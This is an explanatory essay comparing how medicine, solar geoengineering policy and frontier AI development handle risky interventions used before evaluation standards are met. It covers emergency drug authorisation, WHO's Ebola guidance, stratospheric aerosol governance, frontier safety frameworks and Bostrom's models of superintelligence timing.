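# Governing risky interventions used in emergencies before evaluation standards are settled

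## What the problem is, and the cases it arises in

In a crisis, governments, companies and doctors sometimes have to decide whether to use a powerful measure that might help but hasn't had the testing people would normally demand. The crisis may do more damage if they wait, but the measure may cause new harm. Regulators faced this choice with vaccines and treatments during the Covid-19 pandemic. A government could face it over a proposal to cool a fast-warming planet by reflecting sunlight. An AI company could face it if a rival is about to release a powerful system while the company is still testing its own.

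One response is to agree on the rules before an emergency. People who work on public health, climate policy and AI governance disagree about whether such rules can remain in force during a crisis, and whether they should.

A few terms recur in all three fields. An *intervention* is a measure that is meant to prevent or reduce a large harm but may itself cause one. An *evaluation standard* is a rule that sets what evidence people need before they may use an intervention, what result counts as a pass, and who judges. An intervention is *unproven* if it has not yet met such a standard, or if nobody has agreed on one.

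An *emergency* is a situation that someone says combines grave risk, too little time for normal procedure and no adequate alternative. The definition includes "someone says" because each part of the claim can be false, and the people making it may be the ones who want to use the intervention. The foreword to *One Atmosphere* (2023), a review of sunlight reflection for the United Nations Environment Programme, puts the word in quotation marks when it mentions growing calls for "emergency" options to limit warming.

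A *pre-commitment* is a step a decision-maker takes now to make a later choice impossible, harder, or subject to someone else's consent. For example, a state makes a pre-commitment when it signs a treaty giving other states a veto over its climate interventions. A minister's promise to be careful is not a pre-commitment, because it does not restrict the minister's later choices in any of these ways.

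### How much of a standard exists

Sometimes an authority waives a full standard that already exists. Everyone can then see which evidence is missing, and researchers can collect it later. Lawyers use the term *escape clause* for a provision that lets an authority relax a standard under written conditions.

In other cases the standard exists only in outline. For example, the parties may have agreed that the evidence must be "adequate", but not how much is adequate or who decides. Supporters of the intervention can then claim to have met the standard and opponents can deny it without either side misreading the text.

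Sometimes no standard exists, and people have to write the rule while applying it, in the middle of a crisis and with a stake in the decision. This is the hardest position in which to resist a bad idea or defend a good one, because there is no established test to judge the intervention by.

### Medicine: an exception written into law

Medicine has the most complete standards of the three fields, and in the United States the exception to them is also written into statute. A company that wants to sell a new drug there must normally show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe for its labeled use and provide "substantial evidence" that it works. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines that phrase in terms of adequate and well-controlled investigations, usually trials that compare patients who received the drug with similar patients who did not. Vaccines have a parallel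 licensing process, in which the maker must show that the product is safe, pure and potent.

In the early 2000s Congress added a route for emergencies, the *emergency use authorisation*, in section 564 of the same Act. The process starts with a finding, usually by a cabinet secretary, that an emergency or a serious threat of one exists. The Secretary of Health and Human Services then declares that the circumstances justify emergency authorisations. Only after that declaration may the FDA authorise a particular product, and it must first conclude that:

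- the disease-causing agent or other threat can cause a serious or life-threatening disease or condition;
- on the totality of the scientific evidence available, it is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective against it;
- the product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks;
- no adequate, approved and available alternative exists.

The second condition is the largest concession, because full approval requires substantial evidence that a drug works, while an emergency authorisation requires only a reasonable belief that it *may* work. The FDA has to consider data from controlled trials only if such data are available. The authorisation lapses when the health secretary ends the declaration, and the FDA can revoke it sooner if the conditions no longer hold.

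The FDA must therefore check for each product that the risk is grave and that there is no alternative, which are two of the three claims that make up an emergency. The officials who declare the emergency judge the third, that time is short. But manufacturers cannot declare the emergency themselves, and the FDA has a fuller standard to return to when it ends.

### Cooling the planet

Climate policy has nothing as developed. *Solar radiation modification* (SRM) is a family of proposed methods for cooling the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight into space. Researchers have studied one of them, *stratospheric aerosol injection* (SAI), far more than the others.

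In the most common version, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide gas into the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere that begins about 8 km up at high latitudes and about 20 km up in the tropics. *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a briefing from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, explains that the gas would turn into fine sulphate particles over about a month. Winds would spread the particles across the hemisphere within a few months, and they would reflect part of the incoming sunlight back to space before it could warm the surface.

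SAI places particles in the stratosphere because they last longer there, typically one to two years, whereas rain and cloud clear them from the lower atmosphere in days or weeks. Carbon dioxide lasts much longer still. Natural processes remove about 40 per cent of a pulse of carbon dioxide in 20 years and another 20 per cent within a century, but a fifth remains after a thousand years. SAI would mask the warming from that gas without removing it, so someone would have to keep replenishing the particles for as long as the world wanted the cooling, which the Royal Society thinks could be many decades or even centuries. If the flights stopped suddenly, the masked warming would return quickly, an effect known as *termination shock*.

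Where the particles are released matters as much as how many there are. Material released in one hemisphere mostly stays there unless the release is near the equator. In climate models, cooling only one hemisphere or injecting only near the equator can greatly change tropical rainfall, while releases at around 30° north and south cool the planet more evenly. A country acting alone could therefore do serious damage with a technique that looks tolerable when countries coordinate.

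Volcanoes provide the best natural evidence on stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI). In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines threw about 17 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the atmosphere. The Royal Society puts the peak cooling that followed at around 0.3°C, while *Options for the responsible governance of research on solar radiation modification*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Erbach, 2026), gives up to 0.5°C for about a year and a half. Either figure is good evidence that sulphur in the stratosphere cools the surface. It is much weaker evidence about SAI as a policy, because the particles from an eruption are gone before the climate has fully responded, and a programme that ran for decades would produce a different response. Researchers rely on computer models to estimate that response, and fewer groups have run their models for solar radiation modification than for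 ordinary climate change.

Outdoor tests have done little to close the gap. According to Erbach, a degree of cooling would take about as much sulphur dioxide every year as the Pinatubo eruption released. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Governance of solar radiation modification research* (2026), a briefing for British legislators, describes small outdoor experiments as releasing between a kilogram and a tonne of material, and intermediate ones as releasing up to 1,000 tonnes. Even a 1,000-tonne release would be about one 17,000th of what Pinatubo released.

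*Solar radiation management* (Jinnah and Dove, 2025), a history of the field's governance, describes several of the best-known outdoor tests, which were cancelled or stopped. A British project called SPICE planned to test a delivery system by spraying a little water from a tethered balloon, but its leader cancelled the field test. Harvard's SCoPEx would have been the first outdoor experiment in stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), but Harvard cancelled it in March 2024. That year, a team in Alameda, California started spraying sea salt to study a different method, brightening low clouds over the ocean, but the city council voted to stop the work. Some research continues, including an Australian programme to shade the Great Barrier Reef. ARIA, a British government funding agency, is backing five more small outdoor experiments.

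In October 2026, *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern* (Mathur, 2026) reported that nobody had yet deployed SRM on a scale that could cool the planet. However, an American startup, Make Sunsets, has been launching balloons of sulphur dioxide and selling "cooling credits" based on these launches. By spring 2025 it had reported releasing about a tenth of a tonne, far too little to affect the climate. *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Green Prophet, 2026) reported that the company was still trading in December 2026, with $527,318 in cash. Its balloons matter mainly as a test of the rules, because a firm with modest funds began releasing material without meeting any agreed scientific standard.

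A government could not order full-scale SAI on the day a crisis broke, because it requires special high-altitude aircraft that Erbach estimates would take around a decade to develop. Governments could use that time to write a standard.

### The rules for sunlight reflection

The closest thing to a global rule is a 2010 decision on geoengineering (large-scale intervention in the climate) by the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty on protecting species and ecosystems. Under the decision, which appears on the convention's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity* page, no climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity should go ahead until there is an "adequate scientific basis" for it and governments have appropriately considered the risks. The exception is small-scale research in a controlled setting, if it is justified by the need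 for specific data and its impacts are thoroughly assessed first.

Campaigners and many officials call this decision a moratorium. Jinnah and Dove object that it is not one in law, because the parties "invited" governments to act, whereas a binding rule would have said that they "shall". The United States, where much of the research takes place, is not a party to the treaty. The decision's wording supports Jinnah and Dove and is, if anything, weaker than they suggest, because the parties invited governments only "to consider the guidance", according to national circumstances and priorities. The parties reaffirmed the decision in November 2024, and ETC Group (2024), which campaigns against geoengineering, stresses that this time they urged governments to ensure that it takes effect. That is firmer than an invitation, but it does not create a legal duty either.

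The decision has limited legal force, but its more basic weakness as an evaluation standard is that it does not define an adequate scientific basis or name anyone to judge whether one exists. At their next conference, the parties noted that no single geoengineering approach met basic criteria for effectiveness, safety and affordability, and that governments had no common understanding of where a control mechanism should be located.

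Other law is relevant to SRM. The Environmental Modification Convention bans hostile or military uses of such techniques, and governments could in theory extend the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, to substances used for SAI. *Regulating the Unthinkable* (Alemanno and Sugiyama, 2026), a review of a set of legal studies, concludes that the field is not a legal vacuum and that existing rules mostly give states grounds for restricting SRM. But none of these treaties specifies what evidence would justify using SRM, and there is no dedicated, binding international framework for it. At the United Nations Environment Assembly in 2019 and again in 2024, governments failed to agree on far more modest steps towards one, such as a scientific assessment or an expert group.

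The precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty about serious harm calls for caution, does not settle whether to use SRM. Opponents invoke it against SRM, and some supporters invoke it in favor of research, arguing that the world may one day need the option. Alemanno and Sugiyama report that two of their contributors, Davies and Vinders, found that the principle can inform the choice between using SRM and not using it but cannot determine it.

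As a result, serious people reach opposite verdicts from much the same research. In September 2026 David Keith, a geophysicist at the University of Chicago, told a meeting covered in *Solar geoengineering has no 'showstopper' risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026) that 25 years of work had turned up few significant new risks and that the harms looked small next to the benefits. Keith thought the field lacked "trusted assessment of the science we already have". Four months earlier, a UNEP working paper had found that SRM is not "a viable climate response", words that campaigners for a ban quote approvingly in *Precaution Means Non-Use*. But UNEP also called for further assessment, as reported by SRM360, a website that follows the field.

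Part of this disagreement is about whether to evaluate SAI as its designers would run it or as governments would probably run it. Keith's claim covered relatively small amounts of reflection, balanced between the hemispheres. According to the campaigners' summary, UNEP openly acknowledges in its paper that the projected benefits depend on idealised assumptions. An evaluation standard would have to specify which version of SAI must pass, and no one has settled that.

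At least a draft of the technical part now exists. Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, writes that after six decades the field still has no shared plan for finding out whether the world could ever use stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) responsibly. Gruener heads Reflective, a non-profit research organisation whose *SAI Research Roadmap* sets out 45 research activities in phases. The roadmap starts with work on existing evidence, then moves to small outdoor experiments, tests of how particles spread around the globe, and finally cooling under close monitoring. The phases are separated by *stage gates*, where a project may continue only if it meets criteria set beforehand. By Reflective's estimates, the three phases before any cooling would take 10 to 22 years in total if run one after another. The roadmap is not binding, and a climate crisis could easily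 arrive before the last stage gate.

### Advanced AI

In AI, developers have written most of the standards. A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy on the dangerous abilities it tests its most advanced models for and the safeguards those abilities require. Anthropic, OpenAI and several of their competitors each have one.

The frameworks share a basic design. Each company picks a few kinds of severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out major cyberattacks. For each harm, it describes a *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which a model would need stronger protection. Staff, sometimes with outside testers, then check whether a new model has reached that level or is close to it. If it has, the company is supposed to tighten security against theft of the model, add barriers against misuse, or hold the model back until those protections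 are ready. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

A framework therefore has the parts of an evaluation standard, though some are not worked out in detail. The thresholds are often described in ordinary language, so people can disagree about whether a test result crosses one. The company that built the model and hopes to sell it usually makes that decision, and it can also rewrite the policy. A drug maker in the United States can neither decide whether its own drug meets the FDA's rules nor rewrite them.

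Two questions about AI and emergencies are easy to confuse. One is whether a developer may release or scale up a system before it has finished testing, because of a crisis or a race. Scaling up means training a larger version or spreading the system more widely. The pressure often comes from other developers. A company may argue that a less careful rival will get there first, and the rival may argue the same about the company. The system need not be a remedy for any particular threat, so the medical question of whether it works may have no clear answer.

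The other question is whether to use AI to respond to a crisis that AI did not cause. A health ministry in a pandemic might let an AI system choose which patients get scarce treatment. The operator of an electricity grid under cyberattack might let one rewrite the grid's control software without waiting for human review. This is much closer to using an untested drug, since there is a specific harm to prevent, and one can ask whether the system is likely to prevent it and whether anything safer would work. A frontier safety framework offers little help with those questions because it mainly tests whether a model could do or enable great harm. A model can pass every one of those tests and still be bad at choosing which patients to treat.

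A developer may argue that it must release a system early because defenders need it to find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers get an equally capable one. It would then need to show both that the system is safe enough to release and that defenders would gain more from it than attackers.

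## The case for acting before the evidence is complete

People who want to use an unproven intervention in an emergency usually argue that waiting for evidence is too harmful, not that evidence is unimportant. Their case has four premises: waiting does grave harm, the measure will probably do more good than harm, nothing safer will arrive in time, and nobody can finish the full evaluation in time. If all four are true, a regulator who insists on the normal standard lets people come to harm in order to follow a procedure.

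An official panel accepted this argument in August 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Several experimental drugs and vaccines had shown promise in laboratory animals, but nobody had established whether they were safe or effective in people. The World Health Organization (WHO) asked twelve advisers, including ethicists, Ebola specialists, a drug regulator and a patient advocate, whether doctors could ethically offer these products anyway. In WHO's *Ethical considerations for use of unregistered interventions for Ebola viral disease* (2014), the advisers unanimously agreed that doctors could, under certain conditions. They also wrote that in this outbreak there was "an ethical imperative" to offer the promising products to patients and people at high risk.

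All four premises looked strong in that case. For sunlight reflection and advanced AI, at least one of them is always in dispute.

### Waiting does grave harm

The case for acting before the evidence was complete was hard to deny during the Ebola outbreak. The outbreak was already the largest on record, the disease killed a large share of the people it infected, and the affected countries had more patients than their health systems could handle. People already infected could not wait for trial results due the following year.

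In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes a similar claim about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence could prevent many of these deaths by speeding up medical progress. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Refusing the operation is also risky, because the danger from the disease adds up every month.

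Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching would then raise average life expectancy if the chance of AI killing everyone were below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, that limit would fall to about 33 per cent.

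In one of Bostrom's models, average life expectancy rises even with a 96 per cent chance that everyone dies, because the very long lives in the other 4 per cent of outcomes outweigh the losses. Few people would take that bet for themselves, let alone for everyone else. His later models give each extra year less value as years accumulate, and often still favour accepting a high risk.

The calculation also counts only people alive now, and failure is far worse if the loss of all future generations counts too. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* objected that the analysis assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and that people will still cite it as a reason to speed up. Bostrom replied that concern for existing people is one part of a plausible moral view, but did not claim it is the correct view overall.

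One can reject the case for rushing AI development without appealing to future generations. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom as mostly favouring a rush and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58 and fears dying in an AI catastrophe before 65. Someone who thinks the danger is that great and that close has a selfish reason to want delay.

The 170,000 deaths a day can be attributed to delay only if superintelligence would have prevented them. Likewise, the harm from waiting to use solar radiation modification (SRM) in a hot year is the damage that SRM would have prevented, which is less than the total damage from climate change.

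### The measure probably does more good than harm

The Ebola panel wanted evidence of safety and benefit in animals, particularly in non-human primates. Such evidence is much weaker than evidence from a human trial, because a drug that saves monkeys can fail in people. Supporters of early use reply that a patient who is likely to die has less to lose from a drug that fails. That is fair, but a bad drug can still kill someone who would have survived, or take up nursing time that other patients need.

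The most confident recent claim about SRM comes from David Keith, who said in September 2026 that research has found no "showstoppers" (*Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel*). He stressed that researchers had ample incentives to find big new risks or fundamental problems.

This argument is reasonable, because failing to find a danger is evidence against it if people looked hard and could have seen it. Climate scientists have looked hard at the physical effects of a modest, balanced programme, and anyone who found a fatal flaw would have gained recognition by publishing it. But they can't use a climate model to find out whether a government would stop when its neighbours asked it to, or whether a rival would retaliate. Keith granted that there are "legitimate concerns about governance" and that no intervention of this kind is free of harms.

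The claim also supports emergency use less than it may seem to. A frightened government acting alone is less likely than a group of governments that has planned together for years to run the small, balanced programme Keith had in mind. If Keith is right that the main thing missing is a trusted assessment of existing science, governments could commission one now and would have less need of an exception in a crisis.

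### Nothing safer will arrive in time

Supporters of SRM research often make a *risk-risk* argument. They say that SRM is dangerous but so is a hotter planet, and that it makes no sense to judge one danger without the other. Older assessments weighed the risks of SRM against its benefits, while the newer term emphasises that doing without SRM is risky too. Most people who make this argument want research and don't propose to start using SRM. The Climate Overshoot Commission, an international group of senior political figures, reasoned this way while insisting that nobody should use SRM today.

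Some comparison of this kind is unavoidable. A surgeon who considered only the risks of operating would never operate. But critics argue that the risk-risk framing compares only two futures, one with SRM and one without. They say it leaves out the options of ending fossil fuel use faster, removing more carbon and improving protection against heat and floods, or assumes that policy on them is fixed. They also argue that if the danger is grave enough to justify SRM, it justifies emissions cuts that governments now dismiss as too radical.

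The critics also think the comparison is lopsided. Analysts tend to assume that governments will run SRM competently but keep failing to cut emissions. They may also credit SRM with reducing climate risks that it can't reduce, such as ocean acidification caused by carbon dioxide. And the prospect of SRM could lead governments to cut emissions more slowly, whereas building a defence against asteroids doesn't make an asteroid more likely to hit the Earth.

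Supporters can accept most of this, add the missing options to the comparison, and still have a good point about speed. Because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere so long, even drastic emissions cuts would not cool the planet within a few years, and SRM might. But people can also reduce the harm from heat without cooling the planet, so SRM's speed doesn't make it the only option that would help.

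The Ebola panel faced a milder version of this problem. Isolating patients and tracing their contacts had contained every earlier outbreak, and the panel insisted that experimental drugs must not draw staff or money away from that work. But doctors had no specific treatment, which the panel attributed to companies having no commercial incentive to develop one, despite nearly four decades of outbreaks.

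Someone might object that lowering the standard in an emergency caused by neglect rewards the neglect. The best reply is that the patients in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had not neglected anything, and withholding the drugs would have punished them for other people's choices. That reply is weaker when a large industrial country puts off cutting its emissions and then declares that it has no alternative to SRM.

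In AI, the case for acting early often rests on having no other way to stop a reckless rival. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy had a clause for such an "extreme emergency".

### The evaluation cannot finish in time

Ebola cases are so rare between outbreaks that researchers can find out whether a treatment works in people only during an outbreak. When the panel met, researchers expected to start the first human safety studies of many of the products within two to six months. Waiting for complete evidence before treating anyone would have meant waiting until the epidemic was over, and perhaps still having no evidence when the next one began.

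SRM has a similar difficulty, since nobody can observe how the climate responds to decades of cooling without cooling it for decades. However, doctors can learn from one patient before treating the next, while there is only one planet. The claim that time is short is also harder to believe for SRM, because a government could do much of the evaluation while engineers developed the special aircraft, though by Reflective's estimates perhaps not all of it.

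Early use can also prevent researchers from learning whether a treatment works. In *Emergency use of unproven clinical interventions outside clinical trials*, guidance written for WHO, Mastroleo, Upshur and colleagues (2022) warn that once a health system uses an unproven treatment widely, researchers may find it difficult or impossible to start or complete a proper trial. Patients who can ask for a drug have little reason to join a study in which they might not get it.

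Using an intervention does not by itself produce good evidence. By 2018 more than 200 Ebola patients had received the antiviral drug favipiravir, but researchers had mostly compared them with earlier patients or looked back through records, and experts were still unsure whether the drug helped. The 2014 panel had tried to prevent this by telling doctors they had a moral duty to collect and share data, and researchers they had a duty to run the best trials they could. Researchers did manage to test an Ebola vaccine during the same epidemic.

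Bostrom models how long to delay launching AI to allow time for evaluation. In his second model, the risk of catastrophe falls as safety research advances, but people keep dying of other causes in the meantime. The best wait is longest when research is fairly slow but still fast enough to be worth waiting for. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little. If the starting risk is extremely high and safety research achieves almost nothing, then under the model, it is best never to launch.

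For many of the values Bostrom tries, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. So this argument for speed often allows time for a final evaluation, although Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

When a measure can't be tested in time, waiting is less valuable, but the measure is no more likely to work. The lack of a test therefore doesn't justify using it on its own.

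### How sure a decision-maker has to be

A little arithmetic shows how the premises fit together. Suppose a government can use a measure now or wait for a test that will reveal for certain whether it works. Let *p* be the chance that the measure helps, *D* the loss from delay if it does help, and *H* the harm if it does not. Compared with waiting, acting now saves *D* with probability *p* and causes *H* with probability 1 − *p*. Acting now is better when

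*pD* > (1 − *p*)*H*, which means *p* > *H*/(*H* + *D*).

Suppose *H* is 60 and *D* is 20, in lives or any other common unit. The bar is 60/80, or 0.75, so the government should act only if it thinks the measure has more than a 75 per cent chance of helping. If it could spot a failure early and withdraw the measure, avoiding 80 per cent of the harm, *H* would fall to 12 and the bar to 12/32, or 0.375. A government that put the chance of success at 50 per cent should wait in the first case and act in the second.

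| Situation | *H* | *D* | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 60 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Early withdrawal avoids 80% of the harm | 12 | 20 | 0.375 |
| Another measure prevents half the loss from delay | 60 | 10 | 0.86 |
| Both of these | 12 | 10 | 0.55 |
| Stopping the measure doubles the harm | 120 | 20 | 0.86 |

As the table shows, the dispute over risk-risk arguments matters because leaving out other ways to reduce the damage makes *D* look too large and the bar too low. The table also shows how much the case for acting early depends on whether the intervention can be withdrawn. Doctors can usually stop giving a drug, but suddenly ending a large SRM programme would cause termination shock, and a developer can't recall copies of an AI model that the public has downloaded.

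The formula doesn't include the measure's total benefit, because a government that waits loses only part of it. People often overlook this and argue that an enormous catastrophe justifies a low bar for acting, even when a year's delay would forfeit only a small part of the benefit.

The total benefit, *B*, does matter if the choice is now or never, because it then replaces *D*. If *B* is 240 and *H* is still 60, the required probability of success drops to 0.2. Bostrom's figure of 97 per cent comes from this kind of calculation. *H* is the 40 years that people would lose and *B* is the 1,360 they would gain, so the probability of success needs to be only about 3 per cent. Much of the argument over an emergency is therefore about whether the opportunity will disappear.

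The formula assumes that the test is perfect, that its result arrives while the measure is still useful, and that using the measure early doesn't spoil the test. Real tests make mistakes, which makes waiting less attractive. In the starting example, if the measure is worth 100 when used at once and the test is wrong one time in ten in either direction, the bar for acting falls from 0.75 to about 0.66.

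The formula also treats a small chance of a huge loss as equal to a certain smaller one, and adds up harms and benefits regardless of who receives them. A decision-maker especially worried about ruin would set a higher bar. Even without that worry, the bar would be above 0.99 if *H* were 2,000 and *D* stayed at 20.

The decision to use a drug can differ from the scientific verdict on it, as the Ebola drug ZMapp shows. In a randomised trial, the estimated probability that ZMapp plus standard care was better than standard care alone was 91.2 per cent, below the 97.5 per cent required to establish superiority. As a rule for deciding whether to treat, the 97.5 per cent threshold would make sense if wrongly using the drug did 39 times as much harm as wrongly waiting. That would be a strange ratio for a disease as lethal as Ebola with no proven treatment. Most experts at a 2018 meeting agreed that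 ZMapp's benefits outweighed its risks.

### The conditions WHO attached

The experts who assessed ZMapp were applying a framework that WHO had developed after the 2014 panel. Its name is *monitored emergency use of unregistered and experimental interventions*, or MEURI. WHO had stopped using the older phrase "compassionate use", which has no agreed criteria and in some countries doesn't require doctors to monitor safety or contribute to the evidence. According to WHO's *Notes for the record* (2018), doctors may offer an experimental treatment outside a trial when:

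- no proven effective treatment exists;
- researchers cannot start clinical studies immediately;
- there is at least laboratory or animal evidence that the treatment is safe and works, and a qualified scientific committee has suggested using it because the likely benefits outweigh the risks;
- the national authorities and an ethics committee have approved it;
- there are enough resources to keep the risks low;
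- the patient gives informed consent;
- doctors monitor the results and share them promptly.

Experts can still be selective about unproven drugs under an emergency standard. The 2018 experts, who were advising on an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, supported the antiviral remdesivir but worried that clinics might be unable to run the blood tests needed to use it safely. They supported Regeneron's antibody mixture where ZMapp or remdesivir was not available, and allowed favipiravir only in select circumstances. They wanted more data before recommending a fifth drug, mAb114, whose first human study had just begun.

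The 2022 guidance is stricter in tone. The first panel spoke of a duty to offer promising treatments, while Mastroleo and colleagues describe their use outside trials as a "last resort" that may be permissible in exceptional circumstances. They expanded the list to twelve criteria and said that nobody may declare an emergency use to escape research rules or to avoid a feasible trial. They were writing after doctors had used many unproven Covid-19 treatments in ways that often ignored the framework. Earlier WHO guidance relied on patients' right to weigh the risks themselves and on the chance of helping them. Mastroleo and colleagues add that when each patient tries to get an unproven drug, they may all lose the research that would show whether it works.

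Some ethicists doubt that monitored emergency use makes sense as a separate category. Schaefer (2024), in *If it walks like a duck…*, argues that it is a form of research. If that is right, the rules for research should apply to it, adapted for speed where necessary.

WHO's conditions would be hard to apply to SRM, because people could not opt out of it the way a patient can refuse an injection, and no authority exists that could approve it for everyone. Mastroleo and colleagues leave even mass vaccination with new vaccines to separate guidance because its effects on public health are so different.

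### The defence of necessity in international law

International law has a similar argument for acting early. A state that breaks an obligation to other states can plead *necessity*, meaning that it had no other way to prevent a disaster. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the conditions for this plea in 2001. The International Court of Justice had already accepted the main conditions, from an earlier draft, as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

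When a state pleads necessity for breaching an international obligation, the breach must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a "grave and imminent peril". It must not seriously damage an essential interest of the states owed the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. The plea fails if the obligation itself excludes it, or if the pleading state contributed substantially to the situation. That state is not the only judge of whether it has met these conditions.

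The 1967 *Torrey Canyon* oil spill comes close to the ideal case for acting before the evidence is complete. The tanker ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and its oil threatened the coast. The British government eventually bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. It offered no legal justification, but no state protested. The danger was visible, other attempts had failed, and the bombing was over quickly.

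Thirty years later Hungary failed with a similar plea. Fearing environmental damage, it had suspended and then abandoned work on dams on the Danube that it had agreed by treaty to build with Czechoslovakia. The International Court of Justice was not convinced that stopping the project was Hungary's only option, and found that Hungary had helped bring about the situation.

A government that used SRM in breach of its obligations would struggle to meet almost every condition. The requirement that the peril be imminent is the least clear. The court said in the Hungarian case that a distant peril can be imminent if it is already certain and inevitable, and some climate damage may fit that description. Some scientific uncertainty is also acceptable if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. But a state can't rely on a danger that is merely possible, such as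 a climate tipping point that may or may not be near.

The other conditions are even harder to meet. A state must use any lawful alternative, including cooperation with other states, even if it costs more or is less convenient. SRM could damage the essential interests of many countries by shifting tropical rainfall. A large emitter would also have to explain its own part in causing the warming. A small island state could do so much more easily, but is much less likely to have the aircraft needed to deploy SRM.

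Even a successful plea of necessity would suit solar radiation modification poorly. The plea excuses a breach only while the necessity lasts, but stratospheric aerosol injection might have to continue for decades. It also leaves open whether the state must compensate others for their losses. Only states can make this plea, so an AI company could not use it to excuse an early release.

Corbett (2022), in *The Climate Emergency and Solar Geoengineering*, considers these exceptions in international law inadequate but still wants SRM treated as an emergency measure. In Corbett's view, calling it ordinary "risk management" hides how troubling it is, while calling it an emergency measure forces supporters to offer an extraordinary justification and alerts the public to the danger of abuse. Markusson, however, cautions against emergency arguments in climate policy in *In Case of Emergency Press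 Here*. Markusson thinks they discourage open debate and fears that geoengineering, because its effects are so uncertain, could itself become the emergency.

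## The case for keeping to the standard even in an emergency

People who would keep the normal standard in an emergency doubt that lowering it would make anyone safer, though they often agree that the danger is real. In a crisis, decision-makers are under the most pressure and have the least time to notice a mistake, so a rule written beforehand may be more useful than in ordinary times.

### Judgement under pressure

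In April 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, and Jonathan Kimmelman, an ethicist at McGill University, published "Against pandemic research exceptionalism" in *Science*. In Technology Networks' *Is Research Quality Being Compromised During the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, Kimmelman defined this exceptionalism as "making exceptions to well-established standards of research design, ethics and reporting".

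Kimmelman had studied the flaws of ordinary clinical research for years and expected the pandemic to make them worse. Kimmelman told Contagion, an infectious disease news outlet, that the surprise was "more excuses being made for these problems, and a willingness to overlook them".

Researchers also concentrated on the same idea. An article quoted in *Back to WHAT?*, a paper on research ethics in pandemics, reports that researchers in North America had registered more than 18 trials of hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, for Covid-19. The trials had more than 75,000 patients between them. They tested nearly identical hypotheses and competed for the same patients, while other possible treatments went untested.

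A crisis helps people who have something to sell. The Centre for Future Generations' *From moratorium to mandate* describes a US-Israeli start-up that is raising tens of millions to develop patented solar radiation modification (SRM) technologies and plans to sell them to governments. A climate emergency would bring it customers who have little time to check the product.

However, a crisis also brings information that the people who wrote the rule ten years earlier didn't have, such as how deadly the disease is and which other measures have failed. Pressure is therefore a good reason to take the decision away from anyone with a stake in it, but a weaker reason to forbid changing the rule.

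### What weak evidence costs

London and Kimmelman, quoted by the law blog barnoldlaw in *Panics, Crises and Health Research Ethics* (2020), trace research exceptionalism to three mistaken assumptions. One is that flawed evidence now is better than good evidence later. Treatments routinely look promising in small early studies, only for later trials to fail to confirm the benefit. Even effective drugs rarely have benefits large enough for a small study to detect without randomly assigning patients to treatments.

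Suppose researchers study 100 drugs, of which 10 work. Weak studies make 8 of the working drugs look good, but also 27 of the 90 useless ones. A doctor who picks one of those 35 drugs at random has a 23 per cent chance of picking one that works. If 9 of the working drugs and 2 of the useless ones instead pass rigorous trials, the doctor's chance rises to 9 in 11, or 82 per cent.

The doctor did learn something from the weak studies, since a drug picked blindly would have had only a 10 per cent chance of working. But where a failed measure does three times as much harm as delay, a decision-maker needs to be more than 75 per cent sure before acting, and only the rigorous trials provide that much confidence.

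Another assumption is that randomised trials conflict with a doctor's duty to give each patient the best care. London and Kimmelman answer with *clinical equipoise*, which is uncertainty about whether a treatment is better than the alternatives. In a trial that starts from equipoise, no patient gets care that doctors know to be worse than another available option. This answer is less convincing when the evidence already favours one treatment. Given a 91 per cent chance that ZMapp is better than standard care, a dying patient has good reason to prefer the drug to a place in a trial.

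The remaining assumption is that researchers and their sponsors may organise studies as they like. London and Kimmelman reply that doctors, health systems and governments all depend on the results, so researchers owe them useful ones. Even in a pandemic, a study should meet five conditions:

- *importance*: it addresses a key gap in the evidence;
- *rigorous design*: it can detect a benefit large enough to matter to patients;
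- *analytical integrity*: the researchers register their design in advance and analyse the data as they said they would;
- *complete reporting*: they publish all the planned results promptly;
- *feasibility*: they have a credible chance of recruiting enough patients and finishing while the answer is still useful.

The feasibility condition makes speed part of the standard. Simmons reported in *COVID-19 Treatments* (2020) that London and Kimmelman also want sponsors to use "master protocols", which test several treatments side by side under one statistical framework. They want doctors to join large coordinated trials instead of running small ones without control groups.

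More controversially, they say regulators should direct people to trials instead of granting emergency authorisation to unproven treatments. Followed strictly, this advice would leave little use for the American emergency use authorisation, which Congress created for products that *may* work. The advice is good when a trial has room for everyone who needs the drug, but patients far from a trial hospital would not get the drug.

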